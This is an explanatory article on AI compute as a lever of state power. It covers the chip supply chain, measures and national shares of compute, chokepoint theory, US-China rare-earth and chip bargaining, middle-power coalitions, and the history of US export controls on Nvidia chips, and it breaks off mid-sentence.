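# Access to AI compute as a source of state power, and when countries should invest in AI

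## AI compute: what it is, who makes it and who holds it

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, and the chips, power and buildings that supply it. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are the data-centre GPUs of the American company Nvidia. A few firms in a few countries make these chips, and roughly three quarters of the chips' combined computing power is in the United States. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while the European Union, the Gulf states and others have been trying to get more of them within their own borders.

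*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts spending on compute by the biggest American technology companies at some $670 billion in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. Compute gives governments leverage because it is physical. Algorithms and know-how spread through papers, released models and people, while chips have to be shipped from a very small number of factories. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, argues that this makes compute far easier to control through policy than the other ingredients of AI.

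### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chip begins as a disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer. The manufacturer coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects a circuit pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats the process many times. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print with it. These machines produce features smaller than a virus, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI.

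The US also depends partly on China for the inputs to chipmaking. China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (2026) in the Semafor article *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Google (with its TPU chips) and Amazon (with Trainium), design most AI chips, and Huawei designs them in China. These five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes about half of those chips and over 66 percent of their computing capacity to Nvidia. Google came second by number of chips, mainly with TPUs for its own data centres.

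The four American designers don't fabricate their own AI chips. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Copying its work would require manufacturing at close to the scale of single atoms, and the designers lack the know-how to do that.

The processor TSMC makes needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory built from stacks of thin chips, because AI work moves enormous quantities of numbers in and out of memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together using a technique called CoWoS, which places them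 side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM separately, since a shortage of any one of them limits the output of finished chips. Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that few actors control them and buyers cannot quickly go elsewhere.

Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain because US controls reduced the company's access to TSMC. They made up about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Huawei is further behind when measured by computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a forecast that Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

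The last step is to build the data centre. Technicians mount the chips in servers, wire thousands of servers together to work on one task, and connect the building to cooling and power. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and by December was running an estimated 100,000 of them on more than 200 megawatts, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is about two kilowatts per chip, because the rest of the equipment also uses power. Chips and servers account for most of the capital cost of such a site and cost about the same everywhere. The main difference between countries is the time to power, which is the wait between a project's approval and its first running chips.

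### Why training and inference both need so many chips

Developers train a model by feeding it text or other data, measuring how far off its predictions are, and repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip that is the industry's standard for comparison, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. One H100 at full speed would therefore need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand would need about two months, and longer in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable at the time of their release,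 has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Running a trained model is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but every question requires more, and longer work requires more still. Inference has become much more important now that models act as agents, carrying out tasks over hours instead of replying once. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the chips now on order could run. They converted projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of top-end Nvidia processors, then worked out how many agents each processor could serve. Their estimate was tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could mean these numbers are reached later.

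A third use of compute is running the experiments that lead to better training methods. Egan argues that a country with plenty of compute benefits here too, because it can try more ideas.

A government can avoid the cost of training a model by downloading an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone may copy and run. It must still own or rent chips to run the model, and the number of chips limits how many officials, hospitals or companies the model can serve at once.

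### How to count it

Chip counts are a poor measure of compute because models of chip differ so much, and spending is not much better. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later one did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

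The conversions below use the unit counts and power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data. The last column gives the computing power per megawatt of chips.

| Chip | Designer | H100-equivalents per chip | Watts per chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 | 1,430 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 | 790 |
| H20 | Nvidia, for the Chinese market | 0.15 | 400 | 370 |
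| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 750 | 1,760 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 | 1,350 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 | 2,440 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 | 400 | 880 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 | 1,100 |

The Huawei rows are less certain than the others, because Epoch AI had to allow for doubt about the average specifications of those chips.

Megawatts are the usual unit for data centres, partly because companies announce them and partly because power often limits a site. But megawatts measure electricity, and two 100-megawatt sites can differ several times over in computing power. A 100-megawatt site full of H20s would have about a quarter of the computing power of one full of H100s. Newer chips also do more with each watt, so a gigawatt that a government promises for 2030 should provide much more computing power than a gigawatt today.

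US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high just because it is working with numbers half as long. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 in both cases (1,980 × 8 or 990 × 16). An H20's TPP is about 2,400.

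All of these measures except megawatts are based on peak arithmetic speed, which can be misleading for inference because how fast a model produces text depends heavily on how quickly the chip can fetch parameters from memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li built an index that accounts for both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

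### Who has it, and how fast the total is growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the machines known from public reports and put the US share of computing performance at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, as of March 2025. Its dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so owners who kept their machines secret could have skewed the result. Using a newer method, Phillips-Robins and colleagues also give the United States around 75 percent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5 percent.

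The newer method uses trade records to track chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so these records are a fairly good guide to where the chips go next. From these records and estimates of China's domestic production, Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the same shares. The American share closely matches the one from a count of known machines, which is good reason to trust it. The American share is also rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives 78 percent for the first half of 2026.

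China's share is harder to estimate. It has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips, according to 何, but only 10 percent of the computing power. The average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere because of export controls and reliance on weaker chip models. Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even allowing for these uncertainties, China remains well below the American level.

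Other countries are far behind. All the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one site that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea in public sources. A country can supply something essential to making AI chips without having many of the chips itself. Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and the Netherlands, the only source of EUV machines, is in a bloc with under a twentieth of the world's compute.

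The total to which these shares apply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

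At this rate of growth, a fixed stock of compute quickly shrinks as a share of the world total. If additions grow 2.5-fold every year and nobody retires old chips, the total also grows 2.5-fold, so 60 percent of all compute is less than a year old. A country with 5 percent of the world's compute that bought nothing for a year would end the year with 2 percent. Its chips would also be ageing. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, although such chips stay in wide use for other work.

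### Hosting, owning, operating and supplying

A country can "have" compute by hosting, owning, operating or supplying it. The host is the state on whose territory the data centre stands. The owner holds title to the data centre, and can be a company or government based abroad. The operator runs the machines day to day and decides who may use them and for what. The supplier provides the chips. The national shares above describe where chips are, so they come closest to measuring hosting.

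A data centre's site, owner, chip supplier and users can easily be in different countries. Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in Finland, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents capacity to a German bank. Finnish law applies to the site. The American company owns and operates the data centre and can close the bank's account. US export law affects whether replacement chips arrive. The bank has only remote access, so Germany has this compute only for as long as the contract lasts.

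Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Even the leading AI developers mostly use computers owned by other companies. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a record-holder for size in 2024 and early 2025, and SpaceXAI as its owner.

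Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is on Chinese territory, has a Chinese owner and uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, so a foreign government would find it much harder to switch off than the Finnish site in the example. It is small by current standards, with an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as the largest in the world.

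A similar distinction applies to the supply chain behind the data centre. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data-centre capacity, and records which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. A country's position in an element is headquarters-linked if a firm based in the country supplies the element, wherever production takes place, and territorial if a business mines, makes or delivers the element inside the country, whoever owns that business.

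For some countries the two counts differ widely. Swiss firms are linked to nine positions, and activity in Switzerland to one. Vietnamese firms are linked to one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips for other companies. The Swiss government can try to influence the boards of Swiss firms, but their factories abroad are under other countries' laws. The Vietnamese government can inspect, tax or halt a plant, but the foreign owner may move it. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link by itself establishes government control.

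The report's tallies show how many positions a country holds but little about how important each one is. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines counts as one position, and so does a country's share in something that dozens of others also produce. The report gives a better picture of what governments pay attention to. Across 117 policy documents, about a third of all references to specific elements concern four of them: public subsidy and state investment, standards bodies, rules on hosting and data, and national datasets. A third of the 137 elements are never mentioned in the documents, including some materials and components that no data centre could run without.

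## When control of a supply gives power over other states

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a large state can gain political power by steering its trade towards smaller partners until a break would hurt them far more than it would hurt the large state. A country that sells half its exports to one neighbour has reason to heed that neighbour's wishes even if the neighbour makes no threat. The book drew almost no notice when it appeared, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but it founded the field now called geoeconomics.

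Hirschman wrote about dependence between pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks that many countries share. It argues that companies seeking efficiency tend to build such networks around a few hubs, and that governments later discover what the hubs allow them to do. Its main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. SWIFT's founders wanted something faster than telex and feared depending on a rival system owned by a New York bank. About 500 firms used SWIFT in 1977, and some 11,000 financial institutions did by 2016.

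A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also learn about others from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Both also require domestic institutions able to use that authority. The United States could collect enormous amounts of data from American internet companies, but it had no legal means of ordering them to exclude other countries. SWIFT was based in the European Union, but financial regulation there was so fragmented that the EU could control it only when member states agreed unanimously on sanctions.

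*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three tests for whether a dependence is a chokepoint: a country or a group of close allies dominates the market, with a share of around 90 percent; buyers have no substitute in the short term; and a cut-off hurts the target much more than the country imposing it. Medical masks failed the second test. China supplied about three-quarters of US mask imports in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Canada shows why the third test matters. It sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States, so it fits Hirschman's description closely, but a 25 percent tariff would have cost American households an estimated $700 each. The US government exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff on Canada was 3.1 percent.

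An AI input is a chokepoint when it has few suppliers and no quick substitute. A government gains leverage from a chokepoint only if it can refuse the buyers it chooses while serving others, see who ends up using the input, and withstand the losses from refusing.

### Testing AI supplies against oil and uranium

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI supply chain and found that concentration rises towards the physical inputs. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV lithography 10,000.

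These scores count companies, but counting governments makes more sense for measuring state power. By Fishman's figures, four American companies hold over 70 percent of the cloud market. The US government can give orders to all four, so they could be counted as a single seller, which alone would add at least 4,900 to the index. Likewise, Akimitsu's index for organisations that develop frontier models was around 490 in 2025, but it rises to about 5,500 for 2026 when he groups developers by country, because nearly all are American or Chinese.

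The table applies the conditions to five AI supplies and two older strategic goods. The shares for AI are Akimitsu's.

| Supply | Main suppliers | When a cut-off starts to hurt | Can the supplier refuse chosen buyers? | Can the supplier see the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, about 86% | Gradually, as installed chips age | Mostly, but smugglers get some through | Poorly after the sale |
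| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Gradually, while installed machines last | Yes | Yes, since few firms buy them and ASML services them |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, the largest with 57% | Once chipmakers run down their stocks | Yes, if South Korea and the US agree | Only as far as the chipmaker |
| Rented computing | Three largest firms, 63% | At once | Yes | The customer and the amount, less often the content |
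| Model access | Largest firm, 19% of use | At once | Yes for closed models, no for downloaded ones | Yes for closed models, no for downloaded ones |
| Oil | Many | When stocks run down | Poorly, since traders resell it | Poorly |
| Enriched uranium | A handful, the largest Russian | After a year or more | Yes | Yes, with international inspectors |

Oil is the weakest case for targeted pressure. Farrell and Newman note that the market is too diversified to have a single point of control. If one producer refuses a buyer, the buyer can turn to another. But about 20 percent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2026 Iran disrupted traffic there by striking a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles. Tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing while those carrying other Gulf states' oil held back. A fifth of world supply, well below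 Fishman's 90 percent, was enough to send prices soaring. But higher prices hit every importer, so the strait is a poor tool for putting pressure on a single country.

Enriched uranium resembles AI chips more closely. Few suppliers can make it, new plants take years to build, and a reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel already in its core. But international inspectors account for uranium in most countries, while no comparable body tracks AI chips, and smugglers have taken large numbers of them into China. Uranium also keeps its value in storage, so a government can stockpile several years of fuel, whereas a stockpile of chips becomes outdated as better ones arrive.

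Denying a country chips works slowly, because its existing data centres keep running. The damage comes as compute grows in other countries, which quickly shrinks the target's share of the world total. Nvidia's dominance also rests partly on software. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that changing chips can mean rewriting programs and retraining engineers, so an equally fast rival chip is not a full substitute.

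Raising the price can do more harm with chips than with most chokepoints further up the supply chain. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. For gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts, θ is close to zero, so a supplier can do little harm by charging more, though it can do a great deal by refusing to sell. For chips in a data centre, θ is large, so a supplier can also do harm by raising the price, as can a government by taxing exports.

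Lithography meets the tests for concentration and substitution better than anything else on the list, but the Dutch government does not control it alone. The light source in an EUV machine comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government also has some legal control over the machine. Memory production is divided between South Korean and American firms, so either government could cause a severe shortage, but neither could cut a buyer off completely without the other.

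Suppliers have the quickest control over computing that they rent out. A supplier can close an account in minutes, and it knows who its customers are and how much capacity they use. It can also change the terms mid-contract, for example by asking for proof of identity or limiting certain uses. A chipmaker does not have this control over chips it has already sold.

Closed models also give quick control, and their developers can usually see what users ask for, but substitutes are much easier to find. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. OpenRouter may not represent the wider market, but the figure suggests that many users can do without a closed American model. A government that needs the best model, for instance to defend its networks against attackers who have it,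 has far fewer options.

The US government often applies this pressure to companies rather than to other governments. In a 2026 paper on choosing targets, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a dominant state gains when a company loses little by meeting a demand that is worth much more to the state. A data-centre operator in Malaysia that turns away a Chinese client may lose only that customer, but it may lose its whole business if it is cut off from Nvidia chips. It therefore has a strong reason to comply, even if the Malaysian government objects.

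### Why leverage wears out

A threat to cut off supply gives the target a reason to find another supplier. In 2018 the United States barred the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American components, and within weeks ZTE said its main operations had ceased. President Trump lifted the penalty after Xi Jinping asked him to. But Farrell and Newman report that the episode appears to have prompted China's government to rethink its reliance on foreign chips.

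Countries that were not targeted learn the same lesson. China began building its own payment system, CIPS, after watching the United States restrict Russian companies' access to finance in 2014. CIPS now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Fishman describes it as an insurance policy because China could expand it in a crisis, though it remains much smaller than SWIFT. He also warns against tightening restrictions gradually, because each step gives the target time to find workarounds before the next.

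Even a small alternative source can take away much of a supplier's power. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a dominant state's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an entire supply. In a common economic formula for imperfect substitutes, losing a supplier that provided a share *s* of an input raises the input's effective cost by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. If σ is 3, losing a supplier of half the input multiplies the cost by 1.4, losing a supplier of 90 percent multiplies it by 3.2, and losing a supplier of 99 percent multiplies it by ten. A buyer that reduces its dependence on a supplier from 99 to 90 percent therefore avoids about three-quarters of the cost increase from losing that supplier.

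The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell more at the same price. That is a poor assumption for advanced chips and memory, where factories are already short of capacity. Building an alternative also takes years. Eight years after the ZTE ban, Huawei's expected output of AI compute is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. American leverage over chips is weakening, but much more slowly than China's leverage over masks did.

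The dominant supplier can also slow its dependents' efforts to diversify. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) observes that states with this kind of leverage resist such efforts because the leverage lasts only as long as the dependence. Buyers also have commercial reasons to stay. Clayton and colleagues show that specialisation and economies of scale, the usual gains from trade, also make every other supplier a worse substitute. If every country tries to end its dependence alone, each departure makes the shared market less valuable to those who remain and encourages them to leave too.

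Governments therefore have to decide what they want the leverage for. Fishman separates measures that weaken a rival from measures that change its behaviour. To weaken a rival, a government should cut off supply now, before the rival finds alternatives. To deter an invasion, it should keep selling and let the rival's dependence grow, because it can only threaten to stop deliveries that it is still making.

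### China's rare earths and the truce

China also has a chokepoint, because it refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Its exports of these metals and magnets earned about $3.4 billion in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that losing 30 percent of the US supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would reduce US GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. The estimate comes from a model, and no disruption has lasted long enough to test it, but even a tenth of that damage would far exceed the cost to China.

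In April 2025 China answered new US tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths. Ford temporarily closed a factory that makes its Explorer SUV, and Raytheon looked for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles. *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* (Freymann, 2025) describes purchasing managers in Europe and East Asia scrambling for supplies as well. The United States agreed to reduce its tariffs in return for China suspending the controls.

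Chips became part of the negotiations a few months later. The US Commerce Department tightened its export rules, and China announced a plan to restrict worldwide sales of products containing Chinese rare earths. The US withdrew its new rules and began to relax limits on sales of Nvidia's advanced chips. It had previously treated chip controls as a security measure outside trade negotiations, but now it was easing them in exchange for magnets.

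Experts disagree about who would win a longer contest. The economist Adam Posen argued in 2025 that China has "escalation dominance", meaning it can answer any American measure with a stronger one. Fishman thinks this underrates the United States, because the dollar, advanced chip technology and jet engines are much harder to replace than refined metals. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the United States could break China's hold on rare earths in two years. Fishman thinks the American weakness is political, because the White House backs down when markets fall or voters fear a recession.

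Network theories do little to explain that weakness. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) criticises Farrell and Newman for explaining a target's response by its place in the network and leaving out its internal politics. The events of 2025 support the criticism, because a map of suppliers would have shown that both countries could do serious harm but not which government would give way first.

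The US and China agreed a truce in autumn 2025, in which the US lowered tariffs in exchange for China pausing its rare-earth controls and making other concessions. In September 2026 they extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. US officials were already complaining that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

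China is also preparing controls on AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that developers have already made public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

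Such a list would give China little leverage over the United States, which has stronger models of its own. It could matter more to countries that have built services on Chinese models and expect the next versions. China could withhold those versions, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had extended its chip rules to more countries and to computing that Chinese clients rent abroad, and Beijing had expressed "strong dissatisfaction", as Ganglani (2026) reports in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes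 linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting, with a brief hug and progress on a new Board of Trade, whose officials had first met the week before. The two leaders expect to meet once more before the truce runs out, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Could middle powers pool their chokepoints?

The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and other middle powers control essential parts of the AI supply chain but have received little in return. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for such countries, argues that they should find a sector needed to turn AI progress into real-world effects, make it as strong as possible, and use it to bargain. His candidates include lithography, industrial data, robotics and factories. A country would ask for a place in the supply of compute, access to models and protection against AI-enabled attacks. Leicht expects a great power in a close race to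 accept, because AI multiplies existing industrial capacity and allies would add to that capacity. He advises negotiating early because he expects the terms to get worse.

Leicht wants each country to bargain with what it has, while *The Future's Not Set*, an essay by the Substack writer guywj, proposes that they bargain together. The essay followed the American export controls of June 2026, which interrupted access to Anthropic's Fable model, and answers a later piece by Leicht on what an allied frontier laboratory would cost. The coalition would negotiate jointly for access to frontier American models, using the assets listed in Judith Dada's article in the *Economist*: lithography in the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, chipmaking equipment in Japan, energy in Canada and Norway, industrial data in Germany, and talent and security expertise in Britain. Chatham House, the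 London foreign-policy institute, similarly argues for pooling because collective action reduces the risk that a larger power isolates or coerces any one member.

Of the assets on the list, lithography and memory come close to meeting the conditions for a chokepoint, and some Japanese equipment may as well. Norwegian electricity and German factory data are useful to AI companies, but those companies can build data centres elsewhere or train on other data. The British government would also find it hard to withhold talent, because researchers can move abroad.

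Even the strong assets are awkward to use. A ban on EUV exports would first hit chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, and would affect American AI companies only later, when planned factories failed to open. A ban on memory would work faster, but it would also cut the output of the chips that coalition members want to buy and cost South Korea's two largest chipmakers a great deal of revenue. The United States could respond the same day by suspending cloud and model access.

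The United States could also retaliate outside AI. The essay concedes that ASML's monopoly has brought the Netherlands more American pressure and almost no leverage, because Washington can escalate in security, finance and trade. Recent threats make this plausible. In January 2026 Trump threatened European allies with tariffs over Greenland, and in March he threatened to cut off all trade with Spain after it refused to let the US military use its bases. But the American public broadly opposed the Greenland threat, and a coalition could hope for similar opposition if retaliation raised prices in the United States.

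The other danger is that the United States makes separate deals with individual governments. Suppose five governments could each gain something worth 10, but only if all five hold firm. If each thinks every other member is 90 percent likely to hold firm, the chance that the other four all do is about 66 percent, so staying in is worth about 6.6. A private American offer worth 7 is then enough to win a member over. If confidence in each partner falls to 70 percent, staying in is worth only about 2.4, and an offer worth 2.5 is enough. The United States can therefore win members over with smaller offers just by making them doubt each other.

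The coalition has some protection against members leaving. Every advanced AI chip needs both a printed processor and fast memory, so blocking the supply of either would stop production even after other members had left. But the last remaining member would then face American retaliation alone, which the coalition is meant to prevent.

The essay replies that any allied project would face the same political problem, and that this one is much cheaper to try. The chokepoints already exist, while Leicht's frontier laboratory would cost around $500 billion and might fail for technical reasons. If the bargaining failed, the members could use the same alliance to build the laboratory. The weakness in this argument is that a failed threat would give American companies a reason to buy more memory from Micron, and Washington a reason to pay for a rival to ASML. Leicht's version carries less of this risk,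 because offering the United States more of something it needs gives it no reason to look for another supplier.

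## How the United States restricts AI chips and rented computing

The United States has restricted access to AI chips since 2022, mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that decides which exports need a licence and who gets one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The law also lets BIS list foreign companies and uses of technology as threats to national security. BIS can impose new controls without first giving notice or inviting comments, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

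### How a sale comes to need a licence

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders Nvidia H100s. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company built them into servers that will go straight to Malaysia. US law covers the sale even though the servers never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Leading chip factories all use American machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including those designed by non-American companies. US law also covers foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25 percent.

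The chip's performance partly determines whether the sale needs a licence. Since 2023 the main threshold has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is about 15,800.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 needs a licence to go to China but not to Germany. In practice, shipments to Malaysia didn't need one either until November 2026.

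BIS also looks at where the buyer is headquartered and who ultimately owns it, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs the same licence as its parent in Beijing. BIS keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions. A listing can extend the licence requirement from AI chips to every product under US export law, including spare parts and software updates.

Even a sale that passes all these tests can need a licence because of what the buyer plans to do. These end-use controls apply when the seller knows of a restricted use, which includes being aware that one is highly probable, so sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking.

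Exports that require a licence can still be approved. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which usually means refusal. It can also require a licence for a particular product without issuing a public rule, by sending the company a letter. Nvidia received such letters in 2022 and 2025.

### From the A100 to the H200

The August 2022 letter covered Nvidia's two best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100. On 7 October 2022 BIS turned the restriction into a general rule and added controls on chipmaking equipment. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed condition singled out chips suited to training, in which thousands of chips must constantly share results.

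Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by slowing the connections between chips without reducing their computing speed. The chips exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, slow enough that they needed no export licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on link speed, which brought both chips under control. It also began to measure performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a company could replace one powerful chip with several small ones, each below the limit. BIS now controlled less powerful data-centre chips if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both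 sets of limits.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP per square millimetre | Controlled for China by the 2022 test? | By the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
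| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but it read from memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so a limit based on TPP still let China buy a good chip for inference. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on some high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link speed, now needed a licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and components it could no longer sell. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids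 fees for licence applications. It also raised little money, since the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20.

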